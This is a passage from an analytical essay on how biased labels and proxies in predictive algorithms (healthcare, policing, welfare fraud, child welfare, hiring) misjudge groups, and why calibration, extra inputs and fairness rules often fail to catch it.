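Borsboom and colleagues proved that this happens generally when ability is normally distributed with equal spread but different averages. In *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected parts of that work and extended it to a much wider family of distributions. They found an exception for distributions with exponential right tails, where suitable people in both groups have the same chance of acceptance. Sorting noisy readings into categories can also affect groups unequally. In a simulation in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, the same random error appeared to misclassify different proportions of infected and uninfected individuals.

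Nobody in the Borsboom example does worse than an equally able person in the other group. Reich describes a case in which they do. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, considers a lender whose model gives the best possible estimate of each applicant's ability to repay. A model with incomplete information makes cautious estimates that stay close to what is typical for similar applicants. If the inputs reflect the difference in average ability between groups, an applicant with true ability a from a group with average μ gets an expected score of

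(1 − γ)μ + γa

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the model can explain. With γ at one half and group averages of 0 and −1, members of the lower group score 0.5 less than equally able members of the higher group. The lender has never seen anyone's group, and the label contains no error.

Reich found the pattern in data from a US Census survey. A model used people's assets, debt and monthly income to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people with more than a high school education paid, compared with 89% of people with less education. At every cutoff, among people who went on to pay, the model approved a smaller share of the less-educated group than of the more-educated group.

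Reich proposes collecting more information about the lower group. At many cutoffs, a model with many more inputs raised the approval rate for less-educated people who paid, though lowering the cutoff for that group would often have raised it more. Collecting more information would not correct an offset in the label.

Whether noise averages out also depends on whether it is in the inputs or the label. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, assumed perfect labels and unlimited data, and added the same amount of noise to everybody's inputs. This flattens the line that a regression fits, and more data does not restore it. They note that noise in the label would not change the fitted line, given enough data. In their example, the true slope is 1 and the groups average 1 and 4. With noisy inputs, the fitted slope is 8/11, and the model underestimates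 the higher group by 0.55 on average. In tests on three real datasets, noise widened the gap in errors between groups in the two where the groups had different distributions, and made no difference in the third, where the groups were similar.

These results complicate the interpretation of the health algorithm. If P itself is the score and both groups have the same spread of need and noise, Arbuzov's formula for the difference in true need between members of B and others at the cutoff becomes

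λd + (1 − λ)(μ_B − μ_O)

Here d is how much the proxy understates B's need relative to others', μ_B and μ_O are the average needs of B and of everyone else, and λ is the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance within a group that reflects real differences in need. The second term comes from noise alone. Black patients in the hospital study were sicker on average, so with a noisy proxy they could have been sicker than White patients with the same score even if d had been zero.

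Noise in the inputs cannot explain the main result, because Obermeyer and colleagues' three models had the same noisy inputs. The differences in whom they selected had to come from the label each was trained to predict. It is harder to say how much noise contributed to the original gap in health.

Groups can also differ in how precisely a proxy measures them. This error is neither differential nor non-differential, because its average is the same across groups but its spread is not. In the programme with places for 3%, suppose there is no offset and the noise has a variance of 0.04 in B but 0.44 in everyone else. B's share of the places falls from 20% to about 10%, because more people outside B land above the cutoff by luck. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) shows that ranking people by raw estimates under-selects the more precisely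 measured group whenever fewer than half get a place. In the paper's model, selecting both groups at the same rate increases the average quality of those selected, because it replaces some people who got in by luck with better candidates.

According to Arbuzov, a selector who allows for noise by pulling each uncertain estimate towards the average has the opposite problem and under-selects the noisier group at a high cutoff, because few of its members keep a high score. A trained model does much the same when its inputs contain little information about a group. Which group is under-selected therefore depends on whether the organisation ranks people by a raw measurement or by a prediction.

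### Offsets in groups nobody compared

An error can look random because nobody has compared the right groups. Across the whole population, the skewed proxy's error averages −0.1 and has the same variance as the noise, 0.04. An analyst who did not know about B could easily mistake it for noise.

Suppose B consists of people who live far from a clinic, and that men and women are equally likely to live that far away. An auditor comparing men with women will find that the programme selects 3% of each. A comparison by race might reveal part of the problem. If 40% of one racial group and 10% of another live far away, and distance is all that matters, the programme selects 2.5% of the first group and 3.2% of the second. The gap by distance is much wider, with the programme selecting 1.0% of people who live far away and 3.5% of everyone else.

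Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that used mobile phone movement to estimate how much people speed, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for actual speeding. A model trained on tickets or arrests could learn this difference from people's addresses, and people of any race in a heavily policed area would then look riskier than they are.

The rule that random errors cancel and systematic ones do not holds only under certain conditions. With enough data, independent noise in a training label does not change the order in which a model ranks people. An offset in the label does change the order if its size differs between sets of people whom the inputs can distinguish, even if nobody has named them as groups. More data of the same kind will not remove that offset. Noise in the inputs, or in a proxy used directly as the score, can also disadvantage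 a group whose average or measurement precision differs from that of most people, but better measurement reduces this harm.

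## How the gap between proxy and target comes to follow group lines

The argument's second premise is that the gap between label and target differs between groups. This needs explaining, because many errors in records, such as typing mistakes and lost forms, have no obvious connection with race, age or income.

Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of target variable bias:

- Outcome measurement error: the recorded outcome differs systematically from the target, as medical spending does from need.
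- Intervention effects: an earlier decision changed the outcome, as when treatment prevented an illness.
- Selective labels: the outcome exists only for people who received a particular decision. A court can observe re-arrest before trial only among the defendants it releases.
- Selection bias: earlier decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the outcome data contain too many of some groups and too few of others.
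- Confounding: the people who made those decisions acted on something that also affects the outcome and is missing from the data, such as what a social worker heard on the phone.

Measurement error can affect any label. The others arise only when the decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it.

### Records of where an institution looked

An arrest appears in the records only if someone commits an offence and a police officer finds out. Drug possession is close to a worst case for using arrests to measure offending, because no victim reports it and the police find it mainly by looking for it.

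Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not depend on the police. They used a national survey of self-reported drug use to model how use in the past month varied with traits such as age, sex, income and race, then applied the model to a simulated population with the same make-up as the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-White, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

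Next, they fed the arrest records into the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen. PredPol uses the type, place and time of past incidents and nothing about race. It would have directed police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. (The arrests those patrols made would then have entered the data for the next forecast.)

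The estimate distributes drug use according to demographic traits, so it would miss a street where use is high for some other reason. People may also answer surveys about drugs dishonestly. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 200-fold difference. A more serious objection is that police may be trying to stop street dealing, which could be concentrated in a few places. The comparison shows that drug arrests are a skewed proxy for drug use, but it is weak evidence of how well they track dealing.

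Hospitals also record only what comes to their attention. The *Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues gives reasons why several of their labels err unevenly:

| What the model is for | Label | Why the label errs unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting preventive care at people about to fall ill | A diagnosis code on a bill to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
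| Scheduling around patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to getting there |
| Emergency triage | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | At the same urgency, resource use varies with race and insurance |
| Deciding where patients go after hospital | A score for physical mobility | The same loss of mobility matters more to people with little income |

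Someone with heart failure who has no regular doctor may never receive a diagnosis code, so they are recorded in the training data as not having the disease. The model then predicts low risk for people with similar inputs, and preventive care goes to others. An unreliable bus service would reduce recorded diagnoses, because fewer passengers would reach a doctor, and increase missed appointments. If a clinic used predicted absences to double-book appointments, those passengers would wait longer when they did arrive. But if it used the same predictions to offer people lifts, any missed appointment would be close to the right target.

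The mobility score may measure everyone's movement equally well, but the decision depends on whether the patient can manage at home, and a patient who can pay for help or a stairlift needs less mobility to do so. A proxy that is equally accurate for everyone can therefore still produce errors that differ between groups, if what it measures has different consequences for each group.

The *Playbook* rates the risk of bias as high in every row, but these ratings are hypotheses for an organisation to check. The *Playbook* team checked the triage index, which nearly every American emergency department uses. Emergency doctors and nurses at a large academic hospital listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. The index was much better at catching these conditions in White patients than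 in Black patients, though the *Playbook* does not give the size of the difference.

### Records of someone's judgement

Other labels are opinions, such as a radiologist's grade for osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists usually grade the X-ray from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Causes outside the knee, such as stress, could explain the difference, or the scale could be missing something inside the knee.

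Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) found a way to separate these explanations in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They used data on 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported, instead of the conventional target, the radiologist's grade. Stress at work does not show up on an X-ray of the knee, so if the network's predictions could account for the extra pain, at least part of the cause of that pain was probably visible in the joint.

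Holding the radiologists' grades constant reduced the gap in pain between Black patients and others by only 9%, compared with 43% when the network's predictions were held constant. The results for poorer and less-educated patients were similar. Much of these patients' extra pain therefore seems to come from features of the knee that the standard scale leaves out.

A model trained on the grades would have reproduced the omission and appeared accurate when tested against more grades. Doctors use severity to help decide who should have a knee replacement, so the omission could prevent patients from getting one.

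Reported pain is an imperfect measure of severity because people describe what they feel differently. But those differences should not show up on an X-ray, unless the network had learned to infer the kind of patient from the image. More than half of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for the network's predictions. The remainder may come from outside the knee, or from damage that X-rays do not show.

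This could happen even if radiologists applied the scale to Black patients exactly as they did to everyone else. Decisions about people's careers are more open to prejudice. An employer who cannot measure whether someone would succeed in a job often uses past hiring decisions as the label, and Coston cites two well-known results. Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's, a medical school in London, withdrew an admissions algorithm that screened out women and racial minorities, as it had learned to do from earlier decisions.

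If past selectors demanded more of women than of men, they accepted women less often than equally able men. Using acceptance as the label carries over the selectors' prejudice, so the label underrates women relative to men. Nothing in the records could correct this, because nobody found out how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Categories that merge different things

Welfare fraud differs from a mistake on a form only in the claimant's intent, which no database records. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects fraudulent intent. An overpayment is claimant error if the claimant gave wrong information without that intent, and official error if the authorities made the mistake. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments in 2025–26 at £6.8 billion for fraud, £2.0 billion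 for claimant error and £1.1 billion for official error. About 31% of the money overpaid involved no suspected fraud.

Even officials disagree about how to classify some cases. Some claimants fail to declare income from another benefit properly, although DWP's records already show it. DWP has attributed some of these cases to the claimant, while the National Audit Office maintains that they are official errors.

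According to Coston, DWP's fraud algorithm used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label, which would combine fraud with honest mistakes. Suppose 2% of claimants in each of two groups commit fraud. One group has simple circumstances, and another 2% of its members make honest mistakes. The other group has irregular earnings or struggles with the forms, and another 6% of its members make honest mistakes. The label is positive for 4% of the first group and 8% of the second, so a model that predicts it perfectly would treat the second group as twice as risky.

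It is hard to confirm that this is what DWP did. Its main model assesses requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for part or all of it early. The model estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent, and a member of staff reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, describes the label only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the description of the datasets. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the training data included fraud referrals, and that the model can flag claims that may contain "fraud and error".

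An internal DWP analysis from February 2024, described in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's fuller assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred members of each group to staff, and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that staff then refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

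| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's referred requests. The figures for people aged 66 and over are more extreme (49.24 and 0.23), though this group made up only 0.1% of the data.

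DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". It decided to keep using the model and retrain it, hoping to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In the model's favour, it was about three times as good at finding fraud as a control sample, and the median delay was one day for people it flagged but staff then approved.

DWP's test for a good result is fairly lenient. It treats a group's two figures as consistent if both are above 1 or both are below 1, and on that basis DWP was satisfied with the results for couples and for people with an illness. Yet the model referred couples slightly less often than single claimants and was wrong far more often when it did, since a referred request from a couple was only about a quarter as likely to end in refusal.

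The results for older claimants are consistent with two explanations. The model may have learned to predict any inaccuracy, while staff refused only the requests they thought fraudulent. Or the label may be fine and the model may predict it badly for older people, a fault like the pulse oximeter's. Nobody outside DWP can tell which is correct without knowing the training label.

Staff refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals, but this is reassuring only if refusal is a reliable sign of fraud. If staff are quicker to suspect foreigners, or if foreigners find it harder to produce the right documents, wrongful refusals count as correct referrals. The assessment gives no figure for how often that happens.

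DWP has disclosed little more since then. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain closed its investigation of the model in August. DWP had assured it, in classified information, that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. That assurance concerns the model's inputs, and the health algorithm did not use race as an input either.

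In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), stated that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. This does not rule out continued use of the advances model, which sends requests for advances to staff for review.

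IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that DWP was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff still making every decision. These reviews are meant to check claims at risk of being incorrect, so any inaccuracy is close to the right target, and merging fraud with error does no harm in itself. The label would still be incomplete if it counted only overpayments. The National Audit Office reports that claimants missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 through their own mistakes, which a review for accuracy should also find. The original problem would return if staff treated everyone the model selected as a suspected fraudster.

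### Outcomes that an earlier decision changed

A record can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. When someone reports a child who may be at risk, an American child-welfare agency decides whether to "screen in" the case, which leads to an investigation and perhaps services for the family, or to screen it out. A model could help by estimating how likely the child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing. But in many cases the agency's records show what happened after it intervened, a problem called decision dependency.

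Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out the difference in symbols. Y is the recorded outcome, here harm to the child, and Y(0) is the outcome that would have followed without intervention. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for cases with inputs X. The agency needs E[Y(0) | X]. The two are related by

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − π(X) · τ(X)

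where π(X) is the share of similar past cases that the agency screened in, and τ(X) is how much this reduced the risk of harm in those cases. The model's estimate is furthest below the true risk when the agency intervened often and the intervention worked well.

In an invented example that shows who is ranked too low, services can help type A families a great deal and type B families very little.

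| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm if screened out | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of harm if screened in | 20% | 25% |
| Share screened in so far | 90% | 20% |
| Harm in the records | 24% | 29% |

The model ranks type B above type A, although type A children face twice the risk without help. If the agency follows the ranking, it will stop intervening in the cases where it has done the most good. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ordinary modelling and evaluation systematically underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from intervention.

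The usual remedy is to train the model only on cases that the agency screened out, where the recorded outcome is Y(0), the outcome without intervention. Zhang and Coston list the assumptions this requires. For every set of inputs, the agency must have screened out at least some cases. It must also be true that, without intervention, screened-in cases would have turned out as badly as screened-out cases with the same inputs.

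The second assumption often looks doubtful. The agency screened out only 10% of type A cases, perhaps because something the caller said was reassuring. If the children in those cases had a 35% risk, the corrected model would put type A at 35% when the true figure is 60%. This is confounding, and no amount of data on the same inputs would reveal it.

Decision dependency follows group lines if the agency intervened more often in one group, or if its help worked better there. Suppose it has screened in poor families more readily than others at the same risk. Its work then makes poor families look safer than they are, and the model ranks them too low. A low score may or may not harm them, because an investigation can bring help but can also be intrusive and frightening.

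The bias could also go the other way. Agencies often use a later report to the authorities as the label for harm, and a family that sees social workers regularly is seen by more people who might file one. Coston mentions the related concern that child-welfare algorithms may simply flag families who have more contact with social services. In that case, intervention would raise the chance of a report even as it lowered the actual risk of harm.

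Analysts now often ask language models to write this kind of model. Zhang and Coston tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in child welfare, health care and employment. When the request gave no guidance about decision dependency, none of the six older models wrote code that dealt with it in the child-welfare and health-care tasks. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In another 57% of child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not solve it in the code.

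The newer models nearly always wrote suitable code once the request explained the intervention and what the predictions were for. When the request specified the target, the assumption and the method, the success rate across all the models was 99–100%. So the models can make the correction but often don't do so unprompted. That matters because, in an Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose whichever outcome measure their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

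### When the bias reverses

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that an algorithm trained on a prejudiced institution's records can favour the group the institution is prejudiced against. They consider decision-makers who determine which people have an outcome in the data at all, such as police officers who choose whom to search. In their basic model, the more biased the officers are against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the results favours that group, an effect they call bias reversal.

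Suppose officers stop people from two groups, B and everyone else, and sense from people's behaviour how likely each person is to be carrying something illegal. In both groups the true probability is spread evenly between 0 and 20%, with an average of 10%. The officers search most people only if the probability is above 12%, but they are prejudiced against B and search its members at anything above 8%. An analyst then builds a model that can tell the groups apart but has no record of anyone's behaviour. Its prediction for each group depends on the label:

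| Label | B | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband found, among people searched | 14% | 16% |
| Contraband found, among everyone stopped | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| The officer's decision to search | 60% | 40% |

With the first label, the model rates B as less risky because the officers searched many members of B on weak suspicion, which lowered the group's average. If the officers became more prejudiced and searched every member of B with more than a 4% chance of carrying something, that average would fall from 14% to 12%. With either of the other labels, the model reproduces the officers' prejudice. When the analyst includes everyone stopped, people who weren't searched count as carrying nothing, so the group that officers search more often appears to carry more.

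Rambachan and Roth likewise conclude that the direction depends on how the decision-maker affects the data and which label the analyst chooses. They illustrate their results with simulations based on New York City's stop-and-frisk records. The reversal requires officers to act on information the model lacks. If the model had the same information as the officers, the people searched would be typical of everyone with the same inputs, and the officers' prejudice would no longer distort the predictions.

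Reversal is a real objection to the assumption that models always disadvantage the people whom institutions already treat badly. It is a weaker objection to the second premise, which says only that the gap differs between groups. In the example, both groups carry contraband equally often, yet each of the three labels ranks one group above the other. The first label makes this mistake at the expense of a different group than the other two do.

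Reversal also depends on the outcome being recorded correctly once someone checks for it. A search meets this condition because it either finds contraband or doesn't. The health algorithm's label was skewed even for patients whose bills the insurer recorded in full, and the knee grades were skewed even for patients who had an X-ray, so the reversal argument gives no reason to expect those errors to change direction.

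Some labels combine two kinds of bias, which can push in opposite directions. Suppose judges release Black defendants only when they seem especially safe, and a model learns from re-arrests among those released. Black defendants as a group then look less risky than they are, because those who seemed riskier stayed in jail and are missing from the data. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods makes Black defendants look riskier than they are, because it leads to more re-arrests for the same behaviour. The two biases could roughly cancel in one city and leave a large error in another.

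An investigator therefore has to establish the second premise separately for each label. Knowing that an institution is biased is not enough to predict which group its model will misjudge. The investigator has to find out who created the record, what had already happened to the person when it was created, and who is missing from the records. Even then, the size of the error, and sometimes its direction, will remain unknown without another measure of the target, such as the survey in Oakland or the patients' own reports of pain.

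## Why accuracy checks, extra data and fairness rules miss the problem

The argument's fourth premise is that the standard checks do not reveal a wrong target. Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, and those records contain the same faulty label.

### Calibrated for the wrong outcome

Checking each group separately doesn't help if the check still uses the label. In the earlier formula, the proxy P is the target T plus an offset b(g) for group g and some noise. If a model's score s is calibrated for P in every group, people in group g with a score of s have an average recorded outcome of s. Their average level of the target is therefore

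E[T | s, g] = s − b(g)

If the offset is −0.5 for group B and zero for everyone else, members of B need 0.5 more than other people with the same score, even though the model passes the calibration test in both groups.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with diabetes in *Designing equitable algorithms*. They used a sample of 18,000 adults from an American health survey that included blood tests and asked participants whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index (BMI), and race or ethnicity, then compared its scores with a better label that counted anyone with either a positive blood test or a diagnosis. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for White patients. The likely reason is that some groups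 see doctors less often, so more of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. Because race or ethnicity was an input, the model could learn each group's rate of diagnosis, including the shortfall from undiagnosed cases.

A biased label can also make a good model look bad. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) simulated 10,000 people in two groups, with a true outcome and several labels, one of which erred differently in each group. They trained a separate model on the true outcome and on each label, then tested whether people with the same score had the same average outcome in both groups. The model trained on the skewed label passed when tested against that label but failed against the true outcome. The model trained on the true outcome failed against the skewed label, so a developer who had only that label would have kept the wrong model.

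### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Many developers give a model every input they have because they expect the useful ones to improve it and the rest to have no effect. This is correct when the model is predicting the label, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it can be wrong when the aim is to predict the target.

Let m be the best prediction of the proxy P from some inputs X, and let M be the best prediction from X and one further input Z. Adding Z reduces the mean squared error for the proxy by E[(M − m)²], the average squared distance that Z moves the predictions. For the target T, their result amounts to

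change in error = E[(M − m)²] − 2 · E[Cov(M, T | X)]

The covariance is positive if, among people with the same X, those whom the larger model scores higher also tend to have more of the target. The first term equals the improvement on the proxy, but here it adds to the error. Adding Z therefore reduces the error for the target only if the covariance term is larger than the first term. If the covariance is zero or negative, any change that Z makes to the predictions increases the error for the target.

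When the larger model is linear in Z, adding Z improves predictions of the proxy and worsens predictions of the target if, among people with the same X, Z's correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs. The formula also implies that adding Z worsens predictions of the target if the two covariances have the same sign but the one with the target is less than half the size of the one with the proxy.

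The main example in the paper is a model that predicts future arrests as a proxy for future crime. People's arrests depend on their behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. All quantities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here we assume policing has no effect on behaviour and set the other links (policing to arrests, behaviour to arrests, past behaviour to future behaviour) to 0.4, as the researchers did in their simulation.

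Suppose two people both have arrest records one standard deviation above average. One lives where policing is one standard deviation above average, and the other lives where it is one standard deviation below.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arrests expected from policing alone | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Left for behaviour and chance to explain | 0.60 | 1.40 |
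| Best estimate of past behaviour | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Best estimate of future behaviour | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Best estimate of future arrests | 0.45 | −0.29 |

Heavy policing accounts for part of the first person's record, so that person has probably committed fewer offences than the second and will probably commit fewer in future. But the police will still be there next year, so the first person is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and so ranks the two in the wrong order for crime. A model that uses only past arrests gives both a score of 0.22.

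At these settings, adding the neighbourhood to the model reduces the mean squared error for arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises it for behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14. Giving everyone the average score of zero would produce an error of 1.00, so the model with the neighbourhood predicts behaviour less accurately than giving everyone the same score.

The result changes if the neighbourhood itself has a large enough effect on behaviour. With the other links still at 0.4, the formulas in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' appendix imply that the correlations have opposite signs only while that effect is below about 0.09, but leaving the neighbourhood out remains better until it reaches about 0.38.

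The researchers then turned to 25,918 real felony cases from a large American county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and number of past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, using the formula

Pr(offence) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. With ρ at −1, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending if arrested in an ordinary district and 21% in a heavily policed one. The smaller model was better at telling offenders from non-offenders when ρ was negative, and the larger model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Arrest data alone can't reveal ρ, so the developer has to choose between the models partly on assumptions about crime and policing.

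The second case study has a recorded measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to mimic their hospital records. One model had 150 inputs and the other had 128. The smaller model left out past costs and demographic details, including race, and relied on current health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues counted patients as having high needs if they had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every programme size they considered, selecting patients with the smaller model would have enrolled more high-needs patients and more Black patients than selecting them with the larger one.

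The improvement did not require changing the label, which is useful to an organisation that has no better label. But it depended on knowing which inputs mostly reflect access to care, and the smaller model was still trained to predict cost.

These problems don't arise if the label differs from the target only by independent noise. The best prediction of the label then equals the best prediction of the target plus a constant, so an extra input that improves one prediction also improves the other.

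### Leaving race out or putting it in

The most common fairness rule is to keep race out of a model's inputs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested this with their better diabetes label. They assumed that patients should expect to benefit from screening if their risk was above 1.5%. Without race, the model estimated a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, but nearly 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. It estimated a 1.9% risk for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, but the true rate among such patients was 1.3%. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they should expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would be screened when they should not expect to benefit. Adding race largely removed these errors.

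Including race as a predictor can also compensate for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Family history is a known risk factor, but Black participants were less likely to know theirs. Of the Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of White participants, even though Black participants had a slightly higher rate of colorectal cancer.

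A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants. A model without race applied a single increase of about 26% to everyone, and treated the absence of a reported history as equal evidence of lower risk in both groups. It therefore underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race and let the weight on family history vary with it, the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, and the scores became better calibrated for both groups. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

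Adding race had the opposite effect when Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on the same artificial hospital data to predict medical spending. Without race, White patients at the 55th percentile cost more than Black patients with the same score, which looks like a calibration error that race could correct. Adding race equalised the costs but widened the gap in chronic conditions between the two groups.

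Given patients' race, the model learns that Black patients cost less than White patients with similar records, and it lowers their scores accordingly.

Adding race helped in the cancer study because the error was in an input and the label was fairly sound. The researchers took cancer cases from registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and their main finding held when they defined the outcome in other ways. They warn that adding race may not improve predictions when the label is biased. Even with a good label, there can be reasons to leave race out. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention the danger of encouraging the belief that races differ inherently.

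### Equal selection rates

Some fairness rules require a model to select the same proportion of every group. When groups differ in need, this moves places away from people who need them. In the diabetes data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients had a diabetes risk above 1.5%. Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would mean a cutoff of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that this would harm people in both groups, because some Asian patients would miss a useful test and some White patients would have a needless one.

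Still, this rule can correct for a bad label, because it sets each group's share of places without using the label. In the earlier example of a programme with places for 3% of people, need had the same distribution in group B as in everyone else, but the skewed proxy understated B's need by 0.5. Selecting the top 3% of each group would select exactly the right people.

The rule stops working if B's average need is 0.5 higher than everyone else's and the proxy still understates B's need by 0.5. The recorded values then have the same distribution in both groups, so the programme selects 3% of each without any adjustment and appears fair. Yet members of B get a place only if their true need is at least 2.38, while the threshold for others is 1.88. If the programme ranked people by true need, B would have about 43% of the places instead of 20%.

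### Equal error rates

Other fairness rules require a model to make mistakes equally often in each group. To count mistakes, a developer needs the right answers, and usually takes them from the label.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. A screening model flags 81 of the 90 and 54 of the 60, so it appears to miss 10% of cases in both groups. The undiagnosed people rarely see a doctor and have sparse medical records, and the model flags only half of them. In total, it misses 14 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

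Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some conditions, imposing a fairness rule called equal opportunity on biased data can produce the model that is most accurate on the true outcomes. The rule requires a model to accept the same share of the people with a positive label in each group.

For example, suppose 20% of job applicants belong to group B, and the two groups are equally qualified. In both groups, 90% of the applicants who look suitable on paper would succeed in the job, as would 10% of the rest. But past managers recorded a random 60% of B's successes as failures, so only 36% of B's suitable-looking applicants are labelled as successes. Because that is less than half, an ordinary model makes the fewest errors against the recorded labels by rejecting everyone in B.

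The equal opportunity rule forbids this unless the model also rejects everyone else, which would add a great many mistakes in the larger, correctly labelled group. The right model accepts every applicant who looks suitable, whichever group they belong to, and it also makes the fewest apparent mistakes of any model the rule allows.

The proof assumes unlimited data and needs several conditions:

- The true outcome is equally common in both groups, and the inputs predict it equally well.
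- The label's errors within B are random, so the people with wrong labels look like those with correct ones.
- The correctly labelled group is large enough, and the inputs are informative enough. If B is at most a third of the population and the best model errs less than a quarter of the time, any level of mislabelling short of 100% is tolerable.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that, in this setting, the inequalities behind the third condition are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', and worked out exactly when equal selection rates succeed, following Blum and Stangl's example of a case where they fail.

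Equalised odds, a stricter rule, can do worse because it also requires equal rates of false positives, meaning acceptances of people with a negative label. In the hiring example, the right model accepts many good members of B whom the managers recorded as failures. These acceptances count as false positives, so the right model violates equalised odds.

The health algorithm does not meet Blum and Stangl's conditions. Black patients in the hospital study were sicker on average, and people with missing diagnoses are unlikely to be a random sample of the sick. In other cases a developer may have outside evidence, such as the survey of drug use in Oakland, that the groups are alike, but can't establish this from the label alone.

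### More data from the under-represented group

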